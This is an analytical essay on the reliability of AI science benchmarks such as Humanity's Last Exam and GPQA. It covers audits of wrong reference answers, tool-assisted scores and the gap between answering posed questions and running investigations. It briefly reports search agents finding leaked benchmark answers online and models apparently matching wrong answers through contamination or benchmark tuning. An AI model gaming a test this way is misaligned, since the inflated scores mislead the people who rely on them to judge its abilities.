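Many of the HLE scores that developers announce come from models that can search the web and run code, so they aren't directly comparable with the scores above. In July 2025, xAI reported 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools and 38.6% with them. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 a month later were 24.8% and 35.2%, and Google's for Gemini 3 Pro that November were 37.5% and 45.8%. Tools added between 8 and 13 points, about as much as the step from one generation of models to the next. Running code probably accounts for part of the gain, since much of the test is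 mathematics.

Whether models passed 50% in 2025 depends on which runs count. xAI reported 50.7% for Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several copies of the model in parallel, but that was with tools and only on the questions without images. It scored 44.4% on the full set. The official leaderboard excludes runs with tools, and the video-meeting company Zoom set up a separate one for them, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, partly because of confusion over which score was the record.

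Models with search tools can also cheat, even by accident, by finding a benchmark's answers online. Researchers at Scale AI reported in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) that search agents found copies of the benchmark, with the answers, for about 3% of questions across HLE, GPQA and a third test. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, which hosted the copies, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15%. At that rate, the copies would raise a total score by perhaps half a point, so they can't explain most of the gain from tools. The effect could grow, even with Hugging Face blocked, as more copies and discussions of the questions appear on other sites.

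Scores with and without tools measure different things. Scientists look things up, so testing a model with tools is in one respect closer to real work. But tools also turn some questions from tests of knowledge into tests of finding the right page, and the score depends on the search engine and the harness as well as the model.

### HLE-Rolling and HLE-Diamond

Phan and colleagues have kept revising the test. They maintain a second version, HLE-Rolling, which they update in response to user comments, their own checks and advice from outside experts. They want researchers to be able to move to it once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the point at which errors in the test stop scores from rising. In the version of September 17, 2026, they also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the private set.

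Correcting a wrong reference answer should raise a good model's score, while replacing an easy question with a hard one lowers it. If "easy" means that current models can solve the question, the replacement also repeats the practice of selecting questions that models fail. Scores on HLE-Rolling therefore aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Each private question that becomes public also leaves fewer for detecting contamination.

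HLE-Diamond is a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations. Half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The September note on HLE-Rolling doesn't mention HLE-Diamond, which leaves open how much the two versions overlap and how the makers chose the 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) adopted HLE-Diamond for its main index on October 27 and gives each model one attempt per question, without tools.

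| Model | HLE-Diamond | Reasoning half | Knowledge half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 78% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 78% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.1 came third with 60%. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%. Artificial Analysis counts it as the best open-weight model (one that others can download and run), although its developer had not yet released the weights. Unlike GPQA Diamond, HLE-Diamond is clearly not saturated, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 31 points higher than Kimi.

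Opus leads GPT-6 Astra only on the knowledge questions. The eight-point gap on 500 questions is about two and a half standard errors, so it is probably real. It may matter less for an agent that can look facts up, though the exam's makers tried to remove the facts that are easiest to find. The two models are level on the reasoning half, so the overall score doesn't help anyone choose between them for work that mostly needs reasoning.

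The difference between the 68% and the 54.8% at the top of the original leaderboard doesn't isolate the effect of cleaning up the test. The questions differ in difficulty as well as in quality, and the two evaluators may have tested different models with different settings. Measuring the effect would require running one model on both versions in the same way.

The October scores are somewhat out of date. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in reasoning over the version that scored 60%. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. The best model available now could well score above 68%, especially if it has improved on the knowledge questions, where Opus 5.5 missed 42%.

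## How many reference answers are wrong, and how does that change the scores?

An item is flawed if its question is ambiguous or its reference answer is wrong. A model that knows the science usually loses the point on a flawed item, while a model that makes the same mistake as the question's writer gains it. Estimates of the flawed share of HLE run from about 15% to 29%, depending on which questions the auditors checked and how many experts had to object for a question to count as flawed. The share seems to be much lower in GPQA Diamond, perhaps 3% to 8%.

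### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology

FutureHouse builds AI agents that search the scientific literature. In 2025 it tried its agent on HLE's biology and chemistry questions and noticed that some reference answers looked wrong. It checked the text-only questions in those subjects against published research. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as human review combined with AI analysis. The agent searched the literature for evidence, and experts in the two fields assessed the reference answers and the contributors' reasoning.

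FutureHouse concluded that peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) answers it checked, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. That margin looks too narrow, because it would normally require about 580 questions, and HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. The 3.7 points may instead be one standard error, in which case the 95% interval runs from about 22% to 36%.

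One disputed item asks how long a pharmacist may use a single-dose ampoule after opening it in a sterile environment. The reference answer is one hour, which the contributor took from a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of American drug standards. FutureHouse read the same chapter and found that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, while ampoules must be used immediately. An independent expert agreed. FutureHouse also found slides on the website of California's pharmacy board that could mislead a reader into applying the limit to ampoules. A model therefore loses the point if it follows the standard instead of the slides.

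FutureHouse blamed HLE's incentives, which rewarded trick questions, and its light review for the wrong answers. Reviewers didn't have to verify a contributor's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes. FutureHouse released a smaller set, HLE Bio/Chem Gold, of questions its experts and software had validated.

### The reply from HLE's makers

HLE's makers revised their paper in response. The journal version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, gives an "expert disagreement rate" of 15.4% for the whole public set. The makers recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. When a student's answer differed from the reference answer, the organisers, the question's author and the students discussed it until they agreed. The makers then removed or revised questions with problems like those found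 in the sample, such as answers that depended on rounding, and repeated the exercise on 200 new questions. A sample of 200 leaves a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

They also ran a separate review of biology, chemistry and health questions similar to those FutureHouse had checked, and found disagreement on about 18%. If one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as flawed, the figure rose to 25%. The makers consider this stricter rule close to FutureHouse's method and think it explains most of the difference between their result and FutureHouse's.

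The exam's makers argue for using several reviewers because one expert can easily miss something. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the decades-old paper or basic concept that settled the matter. This seems right, so some of the questions in FutureHouse's 29% are probably sound. But the makers' procedure also lets a question's author defend it, and an author with a prize or a co-authorship at stake is not a neutral judge. I expect the true share of wrong answers in these subjects to lie between the two estimates.

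The makers offer two further defences. The first is that some questions draw on a contributor's own laboratory work, which outsiders can't easily check against the literature. That may well be true, but then nobody else can confirm the reference answer either. The second is that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers wrongly looked for a source that proved it. One question FutureHouse disputed asks which of several foods adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The reference answer is nectar, mainly because the alternatives include species from New Zealand, where there are no snakeflies. FutureHouse found no good source for snakeflies eating nectar. A test-taker could still reach "nectar" by elimination, but the question asks what snakeflies have been recorded eating, so the reference answer needs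 a record to support it.

The makers say a rate of 15% to 18% is in line with other well-known benchmarks, but it is well above the roughly 6.5% of MMLU questions that contain errors.

### HLE-Verified

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest check so far and covers all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It was carried out at Alibaba, which also develops the Qwen models. Outside experts first judged each question, reference answer and worked solution. Several leading models then attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers consistently differed from the reference answer. Alibaba's own experts made the final decision and confirmed 668 items without changes.

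For items that looked repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised items. The remaining 689 are uncertain because the experts disagreed, lacked specialist knowledge or would have needed an assumption that the question didn't state.

Not all of the 1,832 unconfirmed items, which make up 73% of the test, are wrong. Many of the revisions corrected only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, and others fixed notation. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most of the unconfirmed answers were uncertain rather than wrong. But in mathematics, the experts judged the reference answer invalid for 37% of the unconfirmed items, about the same as the 38% in biology and medicine. FutureHouse therefore doesn't seem to have chosen subjects with unusually many invalid answers.

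Some corrections are clear-cut. One item described a patient with a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which moves the eye, and its original answer placed the damage in the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus. Another correction, to a question about speculative decoding, is more debatable. In this technique, a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The question asked for the probability of acceptance if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original.

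The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions, averaged over five runs. "Changed items" are those whose question or reference answer the experts revised.

| Model | All items, original | All items, revised | Changed items, original | Changed items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
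| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report gains of 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the changed items. Alibaba's own model gained 8 points, no more than its competitors did, so there is no sign that the revisions favoured it.

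Dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed items gives the rough share of scored items that changed. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points overall and 38 on the changed items, which gives about 26%. The result is also 26% for four of the other six models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About a quarter of the text-only questions therefore had a defect in the question or reference answer that the experts thought worth fixing. This is higher than the makers' 15.4%, but it includes notation problems that may not have misled anyone.

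The corrections also reduced the models' measured overconfidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed items and from 45% to 36% on the whole set. A model that is confident and right counts as overconfident when the reference answer is wrong, so flawed items account for some of the poor calibration that *Humanity's Last Exam* reported.

### Why selection by failure concentrates errors

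HLE includes only questions that models had failed, and models are very likely to fail a question whose reference answer is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions and 5% have wrong reference answers. The models fail 95% of those 500, so 475 get through. They fail 15% of the 9,500 sound questions, so 1,425 get through. Of the 1,900 questions that remain, 475 have wrong answers, so the filter alone has raised the error rate from 5% to 25%.

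In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong answers, w is how often models fail those and h is how often they fail sound ones, the share of wrong answers after the check is

e·w / (e·w + (1 − e)·h)

The result depends heavily on h, which falls as models improve. If the models failed only 5% of the sound questions, half of the surviving questions would have wrong reference answers. A new exam built the same way with late-2026 models would therefore need much more careful review than HLE had. If the reviewers in the first example caught half of the wrong answers and rejected no sound questions, the share of wrong answers would fall from 25% to 14%.

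The results for HLE-Verified fit this explanation. Sound questions passed the check because they were hard, but many flawed ones passed because the reference answer was wrong. Once the answer is corrected, these flawed questions should be easier than the sound ones. Grok 4.1 Fast gets 43% of the changed items right after correction, while its scores imply about 24% on the unchanged items. For GPT-5.2, the figures are 52% and about 40%. The experts saw the models' answers while repairing the questions and may sometimes have adopted a popular wrong answer, which could explain part of the gap. The unchanged items also include the uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong answers.

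### Flawed items in GPQA

GPQA selected questions that experts answered correctly, which tends to remove wrong reference answers. Suppose 20% of the draft questions have wrong reference answers, and each of two experts has a 25% chance of picking the wrong reference answer on such a question. Both will pick it 6% of the time. If each expert answers a sound question correctly 75% of the time, both will do so 56% of the time. Requiring both experts to agree with the writer then lowers the share of questions with wrong reference answers from 20% to about 3%.

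In practice, Diamond also includes questions that one expert got wrong, if that expert had made a clear mistake. LabIndex, an online catalogue of benchmarks, therefore gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3% rather than 100%.

Experts scored 74%, not counting their own mistakes, on all the questions collected for GPQA before its makers cut the set to 448. This means that up to 26% of the collected questions may have been flawed. The makers expect a much lower rate in the Diamond subset, but they don't think it is zero.

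One question known to be flawed is about Kraus operators, which describe how noise changes a quantum state. It wrongly attributes the operators to the state itself, and one of them has the wrong coefficient. The second expert pointed out the wording, but it stayed because the writers revised their questions only once, after the first expert's comments. A physicist could still find the intended answer, because the other options violated conditions that any valid answer must satisfy. So a flawed question can still be answerable, and its flaw may hardly affect the scores.

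Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for flawed items without asking experts. They used the answers of 114 models to seven benchmarks. On a sound question, stronger models should match the reference answer more often than weaker ones. If they match it less often, the answer may be wrong. Their model of a single item is

P = c + (d − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

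where P is the chance that a model matches the reference answer and θ is the model's overall ability. The item's difficulty is b, and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so P moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. Land and Bikel fit each item twice, with d fixed at 1 and at 0, and flag it if the second version fits the answers better.

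They flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions they could fit, or 3.6%. On the other benchmarks, another language model, GPT-5.4, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. They did not judge the GPQA items, which need a specialist. The method can also flag a correctly labelled question that has a tempting wrong answer. In the drug-binding question, a weak model that guesses picks the correct answer, 38%, a quarter of the time, while a better one that knows the textbook formula confidently picks 50%. If few models on the panel are good enough to avoid that mistake, the question will look mislabelled.

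According to LabIndex, Epoch AI thinks that about 8% of Diamond may be invalid and that at least 90% is valid. That 8% would be about 16 questions, compared with the six that Land and Bikel flagged.

### Small leads and apparent ceilings

If a share f of the items is flawed, a model's score is

s = (1 − f)·a + f·m

where a is now its accuracy on the sound items and m is how often it matches the reference answer on the flawed ones. Take a test with 18% flawed items, and a model that is right on 90% of the sound items and matches 5% of the wrong answers. It scores 0.82 × 0.90 + 0.18 × 0.05, or 74.7%. A reader would take it for a model that fails a quarter of the questions, when it fails only a tenth of those that have a right answer.

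A perfect model would score 82.9% on the same test. If several developers' models stalled at around 83%, errors in the test would be limiting their scores, although the models might appear to have reached the limit of their ability. A score well above 83% would be more worrying, because it would suggest that the model had seen the wrong answers in training or had learned to predict the writers' mistakes. To reach 90%, even a perfect model would have to match 44% of the wrong answers.

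Small leads are also hard to interpret. A second model that answers only 86% of the sound items correctly but matches 30% of the wrong reference answers scores 75.9%, one point above the better model. Adding more questions of the same quality would make this lead look more reliable, because it would shrink the standard error without changing the bias.

Models differ in how often they match wrong answers. On tests of which reply people prefer, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with the wrong label on 78% of the mislabelled items they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suspect contamination or tuning towards the benchmark, but can't tell which. On HLE's changed items, models' original scores range from 8% to 20%, a spread that could shift overall scores by about three points. Some of the matches counted in those scores were legitimate, because the answer was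 right and only the question needed fixing.

The correction did not change the order of the models in the table, apart from separating two that were tied. On most flawed items, every model lost the point, so a large lead on HLE would probably remain after correction. Gaps of two or three points are less reliable, since the correction narrowed Claude Opus 4.5's lead over DeepSeek-V3.2 from 5.1 points to 2.4.

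The best GPQA Diamond scores are already at or above the apparent ceiling. If 8% of the questions were flawed and a perfect model guessed on those, it would average 94%. Vals AI reports a top score of 95.45%, and Artificial Analysis reports 96%. Either fewer than 8% of the questions are flawed, or the best models match the reference answers to flawed questions more often than they would by guessing. Both are plausible, because some flawed questions are still answerable and some GPQA questions have leaked.

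The top three models on Vals AI's list are only about one and a half questions apart. If Diamond had only six flawed questions, two models that guessed on those and answered the rest correctly would typically differ by that much. Specialists could check whether such a lead is real by reviewing the questions the top two models missed and separating the models' errors from flaws in the questions. Each model missed only nine or ten, so there would be at most about 20 to review.

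## What does a posed question leave out of a scientific investigation?

Even if every reference answer in GPQA and HLE were correct, the scores would measure only how often a model solves problems that somebody else has written. Before anyone can write such a problem, a scientist has to decide what to find out, work out which measurements would help, and judge whether the results are good enough to rely on. The main argument against treating these scores as a measure of scientific ability is that the person who wrote the question has already done this work.

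### Two stars as a question and as an investigation

Here is a made-up exam item. Two stars orbit each other once every 4 years, and the average of their closest and farthest distances from each other is 4 astronomical units. (One astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun.) What is their total mass? By Kepler's third law, the total mass in solar masses is the cube of that average distance divided by the square of the period in years. That gives 4³/4² = 64/16, or 4 solar masses. A model that remembers the law and can do the arithmetic answers correctly.

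*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) turns problems like this one into investigations. It simulates pairs of stars and gives agents a tool that returns the stars' positions at any times the agent requests, up to a limit such as 100 observations. The agent is not told the period or the distance.

Suppose the agent observes our two stars every 3 years, and their orbit is circular. The stars complete three quarters of an orbit between observations, which looks the same as a quarter of an orbit in the opposite direction. An agent that assumes the slower motion will infer a period of 12 years and a mass of 64/144, or 0.44 solar masses, which is a ninth of the true value. More observations at the same interval would only repeat the same four positions and use up the budget. One observation six months after the start would distinguish the two periods, because the stars would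 have turned 45 degrees one way if the period is 4 years and 15 degrees the other way if it is 12.

The agent also has to decide when it knows enough. If it overestimates the distance by 5%, its estimate of the mass will be 16% too high, whereas overestimating the period by 5% makes the estimate 9% too low. To get the mass to within 10%, it needs the distance to within about 3%, even if it knows the period exactly.

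The timing of observations matters even more when the orbit is elongated. In one of Koblischke and colleagues' simulations, the stars spend only 0.2% of the time within 5% of their closest approach. An expert's estimate of the closest distance from 100 evenly spaced observations was off by about 70%. A planned set of 50 observations reduced the error to 2%.

### The same contrast in symbols

A posed question is a pair (q, a\*), where q is the text and a\* is the reference answer. The model produces an answer f(q) and scores a point if f(q) = a\*.

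An investigation has more parts. Jain, Bennani and colleagues (2026), in *MAD Physics*, describe one in which the world has a hidden state s(t) that changes over time, such as the positions and speeds of two stars. For its k-th measurement, the agent chooses a time t_k, something to observe o_k and a level of precision σ_k. It receives the reading

y_k = o_k(s(t_k)) + ε_k

where ε_k is a random error of typical size σ_k. Each measurement has a cost C(o_k, σ_k), which is higher when the error is smaller, and K measurements must fit within a budget B:

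C(o_1, σ_1) + ... + C(o_K, σ_K) ≤ B

The agent then has to work out something about the hidden state from its record of measurements and readings. Its result depends on its ability to choose the next measurement given the record so far, and on its ability to turn the finished record into an answer. The exam item tests only the second ability, using a record that somebody else compiled. For the two stars, that record consists of the numbers 4 and 4.

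The item's writer has also made sure that the record contains enough information to determine the answer. *Learning to Think and Explore in 3D World*, a 2026 paper on agents that explore simulated scenes, defines a question as answerable once every state of the world that fits the observations leads to the same answer. For example, an agent that has observed an orbit only at three-year intervals can't determine the mass yet, because a 4-year orbit and a 12-year orbit both fit the observations and imply different masses. When readings contain random errors, the remaining possibilities never agree exactly, so the agent has to decide how much disagreement to accept.

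HLE's rules required every question to be solvable, so a model never needs to check whether a sound question is missing something.

### What the writer has already settled

The table sets out the decisions that the writer of the two-star question made on the model's behalf.

| Decision | In the question | In the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| What to ask | The total mass | Sometimes left to the agent |
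| What to measure | The period and the average distance | Positions, at times the agent chooses |
| Which data matter | Both numbers, and there are no others | Some readings add nothing or mislead |
| Whether the data suffice | The writer has made sure they do | Depends on the errors and on what else fits |
| When to stop | After one answer | When another measurement isn't worth its cost, or the budget runs out |

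Anyone answering the question can also assume that Kepler's law applies. Koblischke and colleagues included a few systems with drag or a different law of gravity, where an agent that uses the textbook formula without checking that it applies can get the wrong mass.

Interactive tests leave some of these decisions to the agent, but rarely all of them. In *TwinLab-Bench*, Wan and Zhu (2026) distinguish three increasingly open abilities: carrying out a given workflow, choosing the next measurements from a given set, and designing experiments. The two-star investigation requires the agent to choose measurements, but the task names the quantity to find, and the tool returns only positions. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* (2026) leaves the question open. Its agents receive a neutral research goal and a fixed dataset, and they must decide what claim the data support, but they can't collect more data.

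### How much a measurement is worth

Expected information gain makes the choice of measurement precise. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956, as *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) recounts. It is the amount by which an experiment should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the hypotheses have probabilities p_1, p_2 and so on, the entropy in bits is

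H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and the expected information gain of an experiment is

EIG = H(before) − Σ P(y) · H(after result y)

where the sum runs over the possible results y and P(y) is the probability of each.

Eight equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 3 bits. A reliable yes-or-no test that splits them four and four always leaves four, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so it provides 1 bit of information. A test that checks only one hypothesis leaves no uncertainty one time in eight. The other seven times it leaves seven hypotheses, or 2.81 bits. The average is 2.46 bits, so the test provides only 0.54. An agent that always splits the hypotheses evenly finds the right one in three tests, while an agent that checks them one by one needs 4.4 on average and may need seven.

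The same calculation applies to the two stars. If periods of 4 and 12 years are equally likely, another observation after a multiple of 3 years provides no information, however precise it is. An observation after six months provides a full bit if it is precise enough to tell the two positions apart.

An even four-and-four split isn't always the best choice, because tests differ in cost. If the even split costs three times as much as checking one hypothesis, the same money buys three separate checks, which together gain 1.55 bits instead of 1. The best measurement also depends on what the agent is trying to find out, which a posed question fixes in advance. If the agent only needs to know whether the first hypothesis is true, checking it directly gains 0.54 bits, which is all the information available on that question, while the even split gains only 0.14.

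Real investigations rarely come with a list of eight hypotheses. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) notes that nobody can compute the gain exactly or search every possible experiment, so its method has a language model propose a limited number of experiments and scores only those. The method can't find the best experiment if the model doesn't propose it.

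Still, the measure seems useful. In *GuessingGame* (2025), language models tried to identify a hidden object by asking questions. Higher information gain per question went with shorter games and greater accuracy for every model and setting. Weaker models could match or beat stronger ones when prompted to ask better questions, which suggests that asking well is partly separate from general ability. Those models are now old, and guessing games are very different from laboratory research.

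### Who makes the argument

Jain and colleagues write that question-answering benchmarks such as GPQA and HLE test knowledge and reasoning but not the ability to collect data, draw inferences from it and plan under constraints. *TRUTHINSIGHTBENCH* similarly concludes that strong results on such tests establish "scientific literacy rather than research conduct". Both papers introduce a rival kind of benchmark, so their authors have an interest in stressing what the existing ones lack.

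Phan and colleagues, who created Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), don't treat a high score as proof of autonomous research ability, because the exam consists of structured academic problems and doesn't test open-ended research or creative problem-solving. They deliberately prohibited open-ended questions, and they expected HLE to be far from the last benchmark for AI.

This argument concerns only what the scores measure directly. A test can still predict an ability it doesn't exercise, so models with high scores may also be good investigators. There are two natural reasons to think so.

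### The reply that every step needs knowledge and reasoning

An agent that knows Kepler's third law can plan to measure only a period and a distance to find the mass, while one that doesn't has to work from accelerations, which takes more steps. Knowledge also helps an agent form hypotheses, and reasoning lets it draw conclusions from readings. A model that fails most GPQA questions would probably make a poor investigator, and in *MAD Physics*, stronger models generally made better predictions.

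This shows that knowledge and reasoning are necessary. To test whether they are enough, researchers can give a model the facts it needs, then have the same model find those facts itself. If reasoning were the main obstacle, the model would score about the same both times.

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removed one necessary fact from each problem and asked models to pick the fact they needed from a list. The best models at the time picked correctly on more than 80% of school mathematics problems, but on less than half of logic and planning problems. Better reasoning helped only to a limited extent, and the models often failed to pick the right fact even when they could solve the complete problem.

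Newer models show the same gap when they have to ask people for information. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), models drew up plans that depended on hidden facts. Their plans had losses of 0.03 to 0.26 (lower is better) when the researchers gave them all the facts, and 0.60 to 0.98 when they had to ask. For every model, missing information added more to the loss than weakness in solving the problem. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan on 58% of the tasks.

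Models can also rank differently when they have to gather the evidence themselves. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) compared medical diagnosis from a complete case description with diagnosis in which the model had to question the patient. Success was about 20% lower on average when the model had to ask questions. GPT-5-mini did better than DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.6 with the full description, but worse than both when it had to gather the evidence.

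*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to laboratory work. Its agents have a limited budget for observations and experiments, which they use to find out which variables directly cause an outcome. A variable that acts only through another one can look like a direct cause. If fertiliser makes leaves grow and larger leaves increase the yield, then adding fertiliser raises the yield even if it has no direct effect. To test for a direct effect, the agent has to change the fertiliser while holding leaf size fixed.

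When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of such controlled experiments, it named exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases. With the same amount of data from experiments that did not hold the other variables fixed, it did so in 9 of 15, although it could have run more experiments to check. In a separate test, they showed it the whole causal structure and asked it only to measure the size of each effect, and it ran no controlled experiments in 15 attempts. The model could evidently use data from controlled experiments but often failed to recognize that it needed them.

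Liu and colleagues also traced errors in 3,779 runs by 13 models, and attributed 94.5% of them to gathering evidence rather than interpreting it. That split probably understates how weak the models are at interpretation, because an agent that never tests a variable has no evidence about it to misread. The comparison between 14 and 9 correct answers doesn't have this problem, though it covers only one model and 15 cases.

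Giving an agent the question can make a large difference, even when it has to collect data either way. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) includes two kinds of test. In the first, the agent can sample data and run experiments, but the question already names the causal effect to examine. In the second, the agent faces a failing system, such as a greenhouse whose output has dropped, and has about 25 controls, 26 measurable signals and 15 experiments to find a fix.

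Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scores 95% on GPQA Diamond, answered 96% of the simplest posed questions correctly, but it found and correctly explained a working fix for fewer than 4% of the failing systems. GPT-6 Astra answered only 62% of the same questions in the same harness, but succeeded on 43% of the systems. This comparison is weakened by how much Astra's results on posed questions depended on the harness. On a harder set, it scored 41% in one harness and 77% in another. Gemini's drop is harder to attribute to the harness, since it did well on the posed questions in every harness.

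Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome and then tests them in turn. When correct explanations were not required, the program found a working fix for 51% of the systems, compared with 53% for Astra, the best agent. The program has no scientific knowledge, but it tests its candidates systematically, which many of the models did not do.

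Some question-answering models can still investigate. On one set of 15 causal problems, Astra found exactly the right causes every time and ran controlled experiments without being told to. Three other models had never run one until Liu and colleagues gave them a written five-step procedure. They then started running controlled experiments and got between 40% and 87% of the problems right. These models were able to carry out a controlled experiment but had not decided to run one, and the writer of an exam question makes that decision for them.

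### The reply that search tools already gather information

A model that answers an HLE question with a search engine is already working as an agent. In the notation above, each search is a measurement that adds to the record. The agent can also have a budget. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) gave agents 5, 10 or 20 tool calls to answer questions meant to be unanswerable from memory.

But letting an agent search restores only some of the missing decisions, because the question and its answer are still fixed. *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions* (2026), a study of search agents on a limited budget, acknowledges that its tests use fixed collections of documents and short answers with known references. A search also returns what someone else has already found and usually interpreted. The agent in the two-star investigation instead gets raw positions, and no web page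 lists the mass of a simulated pair of stars that nobody has observed before. Mistakes in searching also tend to do less damage, since a useless search, unlike a badly chosen experiment, doesn't use up the sample.

Wan and Zhu's results give some idea of how far reading can replace measuring. They built 52 tasks from the records of real laboratories. Agents receive a laboratory's notes and data up to a certain date. They can search the web, with the original source blocked, and request experiments from a simulation based on the full records. Wan and Zhu also ran 33 tasks in which the notes lacked the decisive data with no experiments allowed, and Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash passed none. With the normal experiment budget, DeepSeek-flash passed 6, and at least one of the models tested passed 28.

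The zero is partly due to the study's design. Wan and Zhu chose tasks that needed new data, blocked the page most likely to contain the answer, and gave credit for evidence the agent had obtained itself, so a correct guess could still fail. They also asked Opus 5.5 for the most likely answer to each of the 52 tasks, without tools or data, and it got only 2 right. A good search agent would do much better in a field where someone has already published the decisive measurement.

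## Can questions modelled on research close the gap?

Some newer benchmarks take their questions from researchers' own projects but still give every model the same questions and data. LAB-Bench (2024), an early attempt, consists mostly of multiple-choice biology questions about practical matters such as protocols, figures and DNA sequences. These questions are closer to a biologist's daily work than GPQA's, but each still has one right answer, usually among the options given.

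Three later tests go further. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's collection of research sub-problems that need a long written answer. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) turns small physics projects into problems with exact answers. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues) tests whether models can predict the results of real experiments.

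| Test | What the model gets | What it returns | How evaluators grade it | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, research tasks (60) | A sub-problem from physics, chemistry or biology | A written analysis | Another model awards up to 10 points, and 7 is a pass | 25%, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 (January 2026) |
| CritPt v2, hard subset (40) | A physics problem and a tool for running code | A number, formula or short program | Software compares it with a private answer | 72%, GPT-6 Astra (October 2026) |
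| SciPredict (405) | A description of an experiment and what the scientists measured | The result, as an option, a number or a few sentences | By option, accepted range or rubric | 25%, Gemini 3 Pro |

The two scores of 25% belong to models that are now about a year old, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### Rubrics and partial credit

Forty-five scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, wrote the FrontierScience research tasks. Each task should take a researcher at least three to five hours. One task describes a two-stage method for making a polymer that conducts electricity. The model has to explain why chemists would choose two stages and the catalyst used, how the second stage works under mild conditions, and what determines how well the polymer conducts.

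Such an answer can't be checked against a single number or phrase, so the task's author writes a rubric, which lists what the answer should contain and gives points for each item. One published rubric is about phthalocyanines, ring-shaped molecules used as dyes. An answer earns one point for explaining that the usual one-step synthesis gives chemists little control over certain nitrogen atoms in the ring. It earns half a point for mentioning the limits of that synthesis without focusing on those atoms. GPT-5 reads each answer alongside the rubric and adds up the points. *COMPOSITE-Stem* (2026), another set of expert-written science tasks, says this method assesses the steps of the reasoning as well as the conclusion.

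The headline score leaves out much of this detail because it counts only answers with at least seven points. Suppose a rubric has ten one-point items and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. A model that averages 54% of the points will then pass 25% of the time, while one that averages 70% will pass 65% of the time. GPT-5.2 may therefore have earned more than half of the available points, and a moderate improvement could raise its headline score a great deal. The effect is probably weaker on real tasks, which vary in difficulty and have overlapping rubric items.

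A more basic problem with the phthalocyanine rubric is that it awards several points for explaining the spectra and reactions of compounds with 16 or 17 electrons in the ring system, but the question mentions neither number and supplies no spectra. The sample answer printed with the rubric discusses 20 and 22 electrons instead. The chemists who made these compounds could look at their measurements, but a model has to know or guess what they found, so a task that looks like analysis partly tests recall.

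Rubric scores also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-5's grades did not differ meaningfully from human grades, but they accept that a rubric is less objective than a comparison of two numbers. GPT-5 was also grading itself and a close relative, and those two models tied for first place. To reduce this kind of favouritism, Artificial Analysis splits the rubric grading in one of its own tests among models from three developers. OpenAI also dropped or rewrote tasks on which its internal models scored well, which biases the results against its own models. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so the research scores are weak evidence about which developer's models are best.

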